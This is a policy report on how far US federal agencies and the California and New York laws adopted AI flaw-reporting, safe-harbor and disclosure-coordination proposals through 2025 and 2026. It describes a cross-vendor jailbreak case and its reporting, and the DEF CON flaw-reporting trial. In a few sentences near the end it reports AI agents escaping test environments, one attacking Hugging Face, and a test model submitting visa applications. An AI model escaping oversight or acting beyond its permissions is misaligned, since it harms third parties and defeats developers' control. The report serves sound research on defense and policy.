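# How far developers and governments took up AI flaw-reporting proposals through 2025

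## What was proposed, and how its uptake can be judged

In AI flaw reporting, people outside a company report faults in an AI system to the company or to another body that can act on them. Software companies have had similar arrangements for decades. Someone who finds a security hole in a browser tells its maker privately, allows some weeks or months for a patch, and then publishes the finding. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products, adopted parts of this system, mostly for ordinary security bugs. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and 33 co-authors proposed a fuller system with a standard form for reporting flaws, a broad definition of what outsiders can report, channels that reach every affected company, and legal protection for people who test in good faith.

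A case from the same spring illustrates the difficulty. David Kuszmar, a freelance security researcher, had found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Almost the same wording worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's model. He took it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which, as a coordinator, passes one report to all the affected vendors and manages when it is published. The resulting notice, CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), also covers a related jailbreak from another reporter. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X only on April 8, and published the notice on April 25. According to the notice, various vendors changed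 their services, but the only statement in its vendor entries is from DeepSeek, whose staff called the finding a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was an "architectural-level vulnerability."

Kuszmar had already struggled to report a different jailbreak, which he found in November 2024 in ChatGPT alone. According to heise online's news article *ChatGPT*, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a commercial platform that handles bug reports, and the FBI and other US agencies showed no interest. A second approach to OpenAI, this time with journalists, also failed before CERT/CC finally reached the company. People who find flaws in several companies' models face this trouble with each company. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, which presents a shared reporting form built on the 2025 proposal, recall that researchers repeatedly came to them with such flaws and asked where to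 report them. Often a flaw had to be reported to several places, each with its own form and expectations.

### Four words for what can go wrong

DeepSeek's reply depended on whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, and much policy depends on similar questions. A *flaw*, the broadest of the terms, is a condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has occurred. If a developer promises pictures free of demographic bias and its image generator draws nearly every surgeon as a man, that is a flaw, even though no attacker is involved.

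A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The reference point for the term is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier. Its managers use the word for weaknesses that can damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. One AI-related entry, CVE-2023-29374, easily fits this definition because an attacker could use a language model to run code remotely.

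A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to harm, such as a chatbot's tendency to make up court cases when a user asks for precedents. An *incident* is a real event in which an AI system led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. For example, lawyers have filed briefs that cited invented cases, and *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) points to two such filings in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. These filings harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, although nobody had attacked the AI system. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes the same distinction between actual harm and potential danger. Longpre and colleagues (2026), however, define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in identical words, and assign one term to safety engineers and the other to security professionals.

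The term used to define a reporting channel determines which reports it accepts. A channel for vulnerabilities covers neither the biased image generator nor the invented precedents, and a channel for incidents can cover the precedents only after somebody has relied on them.

### Where the ideas came from

The oldest source of these proposals is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a software practice in which the finder reports a flaw privately and the developer gets time to fix it before it is made public. CERT/CC has brokered such disclosures since 1988. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes extending the practice to machine learning and explains why it would have to change. Users expect a model to make mistakes, so the maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one misfiled email but a great deal from an easy way to get past the filter.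 Developers also retrain models served over the internet without visibly changing the version, so a behavior may be gone by the time anyone tries to reproduce it.

The proposal was to judge a model against its own documentation. The developer publishes an extended model card, which describes the model's purpose and limits, and a flaw is unexpected behavior outside that stated intent and scope. The report template has fields for the vendor, the system and the reporter, a description that separates one-off errors from systematic ones, an explanation of how the behavior contradicts the model card, and sample inputs and outputs. If the vendor rejects a report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the vendor would not show the reporter.

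Under this definition, a developer that promises little can have few flaws. Cattell and colleagues noted this weakness, contrasting Meta's extensive model card for Llama 2 with Mistral's sparse one. They suggested a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, even if the developer had not listed it. The later definition includes implicit policies as well as explicit ones, so it depends less on how much a company writes down.

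Organizers tested the scheme in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants wrote 200 flaw reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one prompt that triggered an already known kind of failure, with no evidence that the failure was systematic. The reviewers then offered $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic findings. Participants submitted so many single-prompt jailbreaks that the reviewers stopped paying the $50 for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer, who had begun with single prompts and was annoyed by the reviewers' decisions, learned to show that a flaw was systematic and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues compared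 each review to a small peer review, which suggests that handling such reports carefully takes substantial work.

Legal protection for researchers has a separate history. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) examined the terms of seven AI companies and found that they forbade much of the testing that reveals flaws. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Some companies offered a safe harbor, a promise not to act against researchers who follow stated rules, but these covered mainly traditional security work, and Meta and Anthropic kept the right to decide who had acted in good faith.

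The paper asked companies for two promises. The legal promise was to bring no claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, or under the part of US copyright law that forbids getting around technical locks. The technical promise was that a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, would hear appeals, and would reinstate people it had wrongly shut out.

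Longpre and colleagues thought such promises would not shelter people with bad intentions, because they protect only those who kept to the rules and can show it afterwards. That seems right for lawsuits, but it is harder to apply to account suspensions, since a company has to decide while a researcher and an attacker may look alike. The paper suggested that universities or nonprofits vet researchers beforehand, or that companies run a transparent appeals process. Neither promise covers criminal liability, which only governments can lift.

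### The March 2025 proposal

Longpre's group based the larger plan on the two papers and the DEF CON trial, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The plan's 34 co-authors came from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and the bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne, so some of them worked at companies that would have to make the proposed changes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, adopts three conventions from software security: evaluators submit flaw reports, developers run disclosure programs, and developers protect evaluators with safe harbors. It also proposes a center to coordinate reports.

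Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, list what a standard flaw report contains:

- the system concerned
- timestamps
- a description of the flaw and of how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first
- for flaws in a model's outputs, statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts

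Most of this resembles an ordinary software bug report. The statistics are included because a model may give a harmful answer once in fifty attempts or every time, and a single screenshot cannot show which. The policy field lets a reporter explain what is wrong when no attacker is involved. A good form is still hard to design because the useful questions depend on whether the flaw has already hurt someone and whether a malicious person could exploit it.

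Testers accept rules of engagement, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarizes as doing no harm to users, safeguarding privacy and reporting responsibly. The 2024 safe-harbor paper gave more detailed rules. Under it, testers examine only the systems that the company has opened to testing, stop immediately if they reach other people's data and delete any copies, and keep findings confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

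Each developer would set up a reporting interface and publish a disclosure policy with rules on how outsiders may test, report and publish. Reporters should be able to stay anonymous and still follow their report while the company reproduces and fixes the problem. Longpre and Appel observe that many companies offer only an email address, which does not allow for this. The policy should cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and should promise no legal action against testers unless there is evidence that they broke the rules. Companies could also pay for reports through bug bounties that cover the wider class of flaws.

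Anonymity may conflict with one lesson from DEF CON, where reviewers wanted a reputation system so that they could spend less time on people with a record of poor submissions. A lasting pseudonym might meet both needs, though it would protect a reporter less than full anonymity.

The most ambitious part is the Disclosure Coordination Center, meant for flaws that, like Kuszmar's jailbreak, carry over from one company's model to another's. Its staff would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including data providers, model developers, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, they would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. Each additional recipient before a fix increases the chance of a leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that a central collection of unfixed flaws could become a target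 for attackers.

The 34 co-authors also made requests of governments. Nadine Farid Johnson, a co-author and policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, says these included requiring system providers to offer safe harbors, exploring disclosure frameworks, and favoring systems open to third-party evaluation in public purchasing.

### A yardstick

Three elements of the proposal determine whether a useful report can be written and delivered: the standard report, broad scope and an external channel. Safe harbor and coordination support these and matter a great deal, but reporting can still work without them, though less well. For instance, a researcher who runs a downloaded model on her own machine has no account to lose, and a flaw that affects only one product needs no coordinator.

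Each part counts as *adopted* if it appears with its substance intact, *diluted* if it appears in a narrower or optional form, and *ignored* if it does not appear.

| Part | Adopted | Diluted | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard report | Outsiders fill in set fields, including system and version, behavior, steps to reproduce, and the policy breached or likely harm | The form lacks some of these fields, makes them optional, or serves only companies' own reports | Free text only, or no form |
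| Broad scope | Safety and trustworthiness flaws count alongside security, before any harm | Only security, only a few named dangers, or only incidents | No mention of AI flaws |
| External channel | Anyone can report without an invitation, gets a reply and can follow the report | Reporters need an invitation or must sign a secrecy agreement, only staff can report, or there is just an email address | No route for outsiders |
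| Safe harbor | No legal action and no suspension for those who keep to published rules | Covers only security work or only lawsuits, or the company alone judges good faith | No promise |
| Coordination | Someone has the task of getting each report to all affected developers and timing publication | Sharing is optional or reaches only some of them | Each recipient keeps its reports |

Some of these boundaries are judgment calls, particularly the one for the email address. The table also omits enforcement, one of the seven dimensions that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses to describe reporting systems. A voluntary pledge and a statute with fines can therefore receive the same verdict.

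Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, publishes the following policy. Anyone can submit a web form that asks for the product, a description of the problem and steps to reproduce it. Staff reply within five days and give the reporter a page to track progress. They accept reports of weaknesses that let an attacker steal data or take over an account, but they direct people reporting jailbreaks, biased answers or invented facts to the app's thumbs-down button. Larkfield promises not to sue researchers it considers to have acted in good faith. The policy does not mention other companies.

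Larkfield's channel counts as adopted. Its report form counts as diluted because it has no field for the version or the policy breached, and its scope counts as diluted because it covers only security. The safe harbor is also diluted, since the company alone judges good faith and has promised nothing about accounts. Coordination is ignored. If Kuszmar brought his jailbreak to Larkfield, he would find a well-run form that doesn't cover it and would end up using the thumbs-down button. Averaging the five verdicts would therefore mislead, because a good channel is little use to someone whose flaw is out of scope.

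### What the evidence can and cannot establish

Laws, pledges and company policies are evidence of what was promised, and a survey, such as a count of AI vendors' published policies, can show how common a promise is. Neither shows whether staff act on the reports they receive. xAI, the developer of Grok, excluded model problems from its bounty program and asked people to send them to a safety address, which a survey of policies would count as a reporting channel. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training program MATS, wrote to that address about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and included screenshots of dangerous answers. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

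Case reports like this one show more of what happens in practice, but they come from people who persisted and were willing to talk. Longpre et al. warned in 2024 that their own informal discussions with colleagues had a similar gap, because they left out researchers already deterred by legal worries. Database records can show that a list accepted a certain kind of flaw, but they can't reveal reports that were never filed. Drafting records are the best guide to why a provision shrank, at least where the drafters published earlier versions.

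It is hardest to show that the proposal caused a later policy, because several similar rules came before it. The US government has required its civilian agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies since 2020. The EU's NIS 2 directive of 2022 required disclosure processes for critical infrastructure, and the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on medical devices includes them. Cattell and colleagues cite all three as precedents. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had bug bounties related to AI by the end of 2023. That December, the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, was already calling for legal protection for AI red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. A 2025 text that recommends "coordinated disclosure" may derive entirely from this older tradition.

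Similar wording is therefore weak evidence of influence. Better evidence would be a drafter citing the proposal, or a company changing its policy after reading it. In the one stated case of this kind, Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 safe-harbor paper by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research," although they still found it unclear which activities the wording protected. This account comes from the proposers themselves, and the change came a year before they published the larger plan.

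## United States federal documents, from the 2023 executive order to the 2025 AI Action Plan

The federal text closest to the researchers' proposals is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It recommends a safe harbor much like the one in the 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, which it cites. But the guide is voluntary, and NIST seems never to have issued a final version. Most other federal documents from 2023 to 2025 deal with companies and agencies sharing information among themselves, which may be useful but does little for an outside researcher with a flaw to report.

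### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, placed one substantial reporting duty on AI developers. Companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the finished models against theft, and the results of their own red-team tests. The order imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

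Flaws could therefore reach the government if the developer's own testers found them. The order gave outsiders no way to report flaws and no protection while testing. Its definition of AI red teaming could have supported broader reporting, since it described a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities", including discriminatory outputs and undesirable behavior. The order also told the health department to plan a central repository for incidents in which AI had harmed patients.

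President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the reporting duty ended with it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. The revocation removed the presidential instruction for NIST to write guidance, but did not by itself withdraw NIST's existing guidance, which was voluntary and rested partly on an earlier statute.

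### NIST's two guides

NIST published its voluntary generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024. The profile applies the agency's general framework for managing AI risk to systems that produce text, images and other content. Incident disclosure is one of its four main concerns. NIST observed that there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents, and that the public databases created in their absence each had their own criteria for what to track.

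The profile suggests that organizations settle on a minimum set of fields for an incident report, such as the system, the reporter, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. It also suggests sharing incidents through public resources like the AI Incident Database. Those fields are adequate for recording an event but less useful for reporting a flaw, because they don't include the steps to reproduce the problem or the policy it breaches. The profile recommends collecting feedback from users and affected communities, but it offers no safe harbor to people who search for flaws.

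AI 800-1 goes much further. In its first draft, from July 2024, NIST already recommended that developers provide safe harbors for outside safety research and publish a disclosure policy for "model safety issues", which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, noted with approval. The second draft, from January 2025, changed "model safety issues" to "model flaws". Its notes cite the coordinated-disclosure paper by Cattell and colleagues for the disclosure policy and Longpre and colleagues for the safe harbor. These citations are unusually direct evidence that the researchers' ideas reached a government drafter. The evidence covers only these two papers, both from 2024, because the March 2025 plan came two months after the draft.

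A developer that followed the second draft would do the following:

- publish a policy on how to share flaws with the company and the public, and on how the company will respond
- promise not to sue external safety researchers or restrict their accounts, if they act in good faith and follow that policy
- set up a formal process for handling concerns from the public, employees and contractors in good time
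- pay bounties for model flaws
- consider giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards

The second item includes both the legal and the technical promise that the 2024 paper asked for. NIST did not say who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, a weakness that Longpre and colleagues had found in existing company policies. Still, a researcher who could point to the published rules would be far better off than under most terms of service at the time.

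The NIST draft is much narrower in scope than the proposal. It adopted the researchers' word "flaw" but defined a model flaw as an issue that could lead to misuse, such as a security vulnerability or a weakness in a model's safeguards. Kuszmar's jailbreak fits this definition. The biased image generator does not, since nobody is misusing it, and neither do the invented court cases, since the draft expressly excludes accidental harm. The draft also covers only large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety.

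The draft is even weaker on reporting a flaw to every company it affects. It recommends that developers collect verified reports of misuse in a standardized format and share them with incident databases and other developers. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, had called for a related measure, an incident reporting mechanism to track misuse after a model's release. But reports of misuse cover only what has already happened, and each developer decides what to verify and share. The draft makes no one responsible for reporting a jailbreak that works on eight services to all eight.

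NIST took comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025, according to its announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. There is little later record of the draft. An update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), on the website of the auditing firm BABL AI, describes the guide as still active in August 2025. There is no sign of a final text after that.

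### The copyright exemption and the bills in Congress

In 2024 the Copyright Office considered whether to give AI researchers some legal protection. Supporters of AI research had asked it to exempt tests of generative AI for bias and other harmful outputs from section 1201, copyright law's ban on getting around technical locks. The office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers already had one.

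The Copyright Office recommended against the proposed exemption from section 1201, and the exemptions issued in October 2024 did not include it. Officials accepted that the research was important but objected that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their own online services. An exemption would not help, because a company could still close an account or limit the number of queries. The Office thought that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

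This reasoning seems right about accounts. If so, the technical promise in the 2024 safe-harbor paper matters more to most testers than the waiver of copyright claims, because a researcher without an account cannot continue even if nobody can sue her. The refusal still left cautious university lawyers without a clear statement that such testing is lawful. FAS had published a proposal to write safe harbor into legislation, but Congress has not enacted such a protection.

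Two bills from 2024 would have expanded federal databases to cover AI. In May, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the bill, NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps defend civilian agencies and critical infrastructure) would have adapted the CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's catalog built on that list, to AI security vulnerabilities. The bill would also have created a public database of voluntarily reported AI security and safety incidents.

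Representatives Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced a more limited bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, that September. NIST would have added AI vulnerabilities to its database, but it would only have consulted others about a possible system for voluntary incident reports. The House Science Committee approved the bill within days, but the full House never voted on it. The Senate bill did not get out of committee, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

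Neither bill would have required a developer to accept an outsider's report or protected the person who sent it. The Senate bill's incident database was the more useful idea for flaws outside security, though a flaw would usually have had to harm someone before it was recorded. In July 2026, Obernolte introduced another, much larger House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy the most advanced AI. It had not become law by early December.

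### The CISA playbook

CISA issued its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) on January 14, 2025, six days before the change of administration. It is intended for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies and other governments. In its announcement, CISA said the playbook's processes are voluntary and cover cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems.

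Partners report incidents and vulnerabilities through CISA's web pages. CISA's staff then validate the information, combine it with other reports, remove identifying details and add context. They may share the result with industry and with federal, state and local agencies, subject to the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels that show how widely recipients may share information. This is a reasonable system for warning many organizations about an attack, but reporting is voluntary, and CISA cannot make a developer fix what a report describes.

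Some of the advice does help outsiders. CISA urges organizations to publish disclosure policies so that security researchers know which tests they may run and where to send their findings. It also tells partners who discover vulnerabilities in deployed federal systems to contact the owner or report through CERT/CC. CERT/CC also takes reports from people outside the collaborative, and it was handling Kuszmar's jailbreak less than two months later. DeepSeek's answer to him shows the problem with extending a security channel to AI without changing what the channel covers.

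### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, a policy document that lists what the White House wants federal agencies to do. The *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the plan as applying primarily to government. The plan places no reporting duty on developers, and the White House would need a law or regulation to create one.

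The AI Action Plan's best-known item in this area is an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Members of such centers, such as banks, warn one another about attacks. CyberScoop reported that the Department of Homeland Security would lead the new center and use it to share intelligence on AI-related threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first such center not tied to a particular sector. Organizations that defend critical infrastructure would exchange information through it. A member might circulate an independent researcher's finding there, but the plan does not give researchers a way to submit findings themselves.

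The plan also calls for federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector through existing mechanisms, but it includes no process for members of the public to report vulnerabilities to those agencies. It also calls for Homeland Security to write guidance for companies on fixing AI vulnerabilities and on countering attackers who use AI.

The incident-response items concern what defenders do after an incident. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST center called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in response standards and frameworks. CISA is to revise federal agencies' incident-response procedures. These changes could help agencies recognize attacks on AI systems sooner, which has some value for flaw reporting because a report is of little use if its recipients don't understand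 it.

One of the plan's proposals does involve outsiders. It calls for a hackathon in which people from American universities would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and for transparency, effectiveness and control. The scope is fairly wide, and the DEF CON trial suggests that such an event can produce good reports if the organizers reward systematic evidence. But people who find flaws after the event would still need somewhere to report them.

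The yardstick gives these verdicts for the five documents. The last column adds whether the document bound developers.

| Document | Standard report | Broad scope | External channel | Safe harbor | Coordination | Binding on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Ignored | Diluted | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Yes, until January 2025 |
| AI 600-1 | Diluted | Diluted | Diluted | Ignored | Diluted | No |
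| AI 800-1, second draft | Diluted | Diluted | Diluted | Adopted | Diluted | No |
| CISA playbook | Diluted | Diluted | Diluted | Diluted | Diluted | No |
| AI Action Plan | Ignored | Diluted | Ignored | Ignored | Diluted | No |

A more generous reader could give AI 800-1 a second "adopted" for its external channel. It recommends that companies handle the public's concerns in good time and explain how they will respond, and it falls short only because it does not recommend letting people who report flaws track their reports. The playbook's channels are quite adequate for an ordinary security hole in an AI product but close to useless for most other flaws, so the verdicts on it depend more on the flaw.

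### What existed by late 2026

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, had told an industry event that the administration was committed to information sharing but wanted to "get that relationship right", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The information technology industry's own center, IT-ISAC, thought a new body was unnecessary and had responded to the plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

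The White House did launch a different clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July 2026. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had told agencies to form one in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle gathers findings from government and industry, sets priorities and coordinates repairs, but does not order companies to make them. The administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

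As described, Gold Eagle resembles the Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre's group wanted, but it handles software vulnerabilities, such as a security hole in a hospital's database, and not problems like a chatbot inventing drug doses. Even for this narrower task, experts in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

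The same order may have made some researchers more nervous. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to gain illegal access to computers, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and contains no exception for good-faith research. The instruction concerns conduct that was already illegal. But researchers wanted a safe harbor partly because they were unsure what counts as authorized access, and the order does not clarify this.

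CAISI mostly works directly with developers. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presents this collaboration as a task from the Action Plan. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Government testers with this access can find flaws that outsiders would miss. But there is no sign that CAISI has set up a channel for reports from independent researchers.

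The federal government has also published less. In November 2026, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The PBS News version, *AP sources* (2026), adds that officials at the center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had already decided not to publish its voluntary framework for vetting frontier models, so only companies that might take part would know the details.

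Incident reporting by developers themselves became a priority that autumn. AI chief executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, and in October his new AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix rogue behavior by their systems. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traced this directive, the task force's first action, to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, is to build the reporting system. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

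Including jailbreaks widens the scope of federal reporting, because earlier federal channels were built around conventional security. But the reports are to come from the companies, and events that year suggest that company reporting is not enough. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months late. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the companies disclosed some of these escapes only after independent researchers had found them.

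At its meeting on November 12, the task force heard about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Its members also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. This is the safe harbor argument applied to infrastructure operators. The administration's account of the meeting, as Constantin relays it, includes no similar discussion about researchers.

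On December 3 the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The auditors would come from outside the companies, but the companies would hire them. The task force did not include CISA, the agency with the most experience of receiving vulnerability reports, and experts warned in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that this could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators. The 2015 law that lets businesses share threat information with each other and the government was also due to expire in December.

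## Incident reporting in the California and New York laws

California and New York require developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents to the state, and let the public report them too. But both laws define these incidents so narrowly that a flaw will almost never qualify before it has hurt someone. Neither law protects outside researchers from lawsuits or account suspensions.

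Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Those amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the act's original text with language much closer to SB 53. Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026, and developers must comply from January 1, 2027.

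### Which companies and which incidents

Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold the 2023 federal executive order used. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large ones.

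The two laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. It is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
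- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

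Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed, so it is the closest either law comes to covering near misses. The definition of a critical safety incident excludes most ordinary AI harms. If a chatbot recommended a fatal drug dose to one patient, for example, neither state's law would count it. CalMatters (2025) reported critics' complaints that California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out disinformation and discrimination.

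### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
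| Public-records requests | Reports are exempt | Reports are exempt |
| Annual summaries begin | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law. In New York, the 72 hours start once a company has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot put off reporting until it has finished a long investigation.

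Officials in both states may pass reports to other government bodies. The annual summaries go to the governor and legislators and contain only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. If a state receives one or two reports in a year, the summary may reveal very little.

The public will learn more from two documents that large developers must publish: a safety framework, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each new frontier model, which includes summaries of its risk assessments. Companies may redact both to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions as far as they can.

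### What an outsider can do

Developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents to California through a web portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law requires the form to cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. New York's office must set up a channel with the same four fields, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

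The two laws require too few fields for a flaw report. Neither requires the form to include questions about which model was involved or how to reproduce the behavior, though officials could add them. Officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. They do not have to reply or tell the developer about the problem, and neither law gives them power to order a repair.

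Each transparency report must also include a way for a person to communicate with the developer. An email address would seem to satisfy this, and the law does not require the developer to answer messages.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions are much stronger, but they protect only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. These provisions are close to what Longpre and Appel wanted for outside reporters.

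Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, but the new protections do not cover independent testers or academics. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out. It exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. The exemption frees a university from the duties the act places on developers, but it doesn't stop a company from suing a professor who tests its model or from closing her account.

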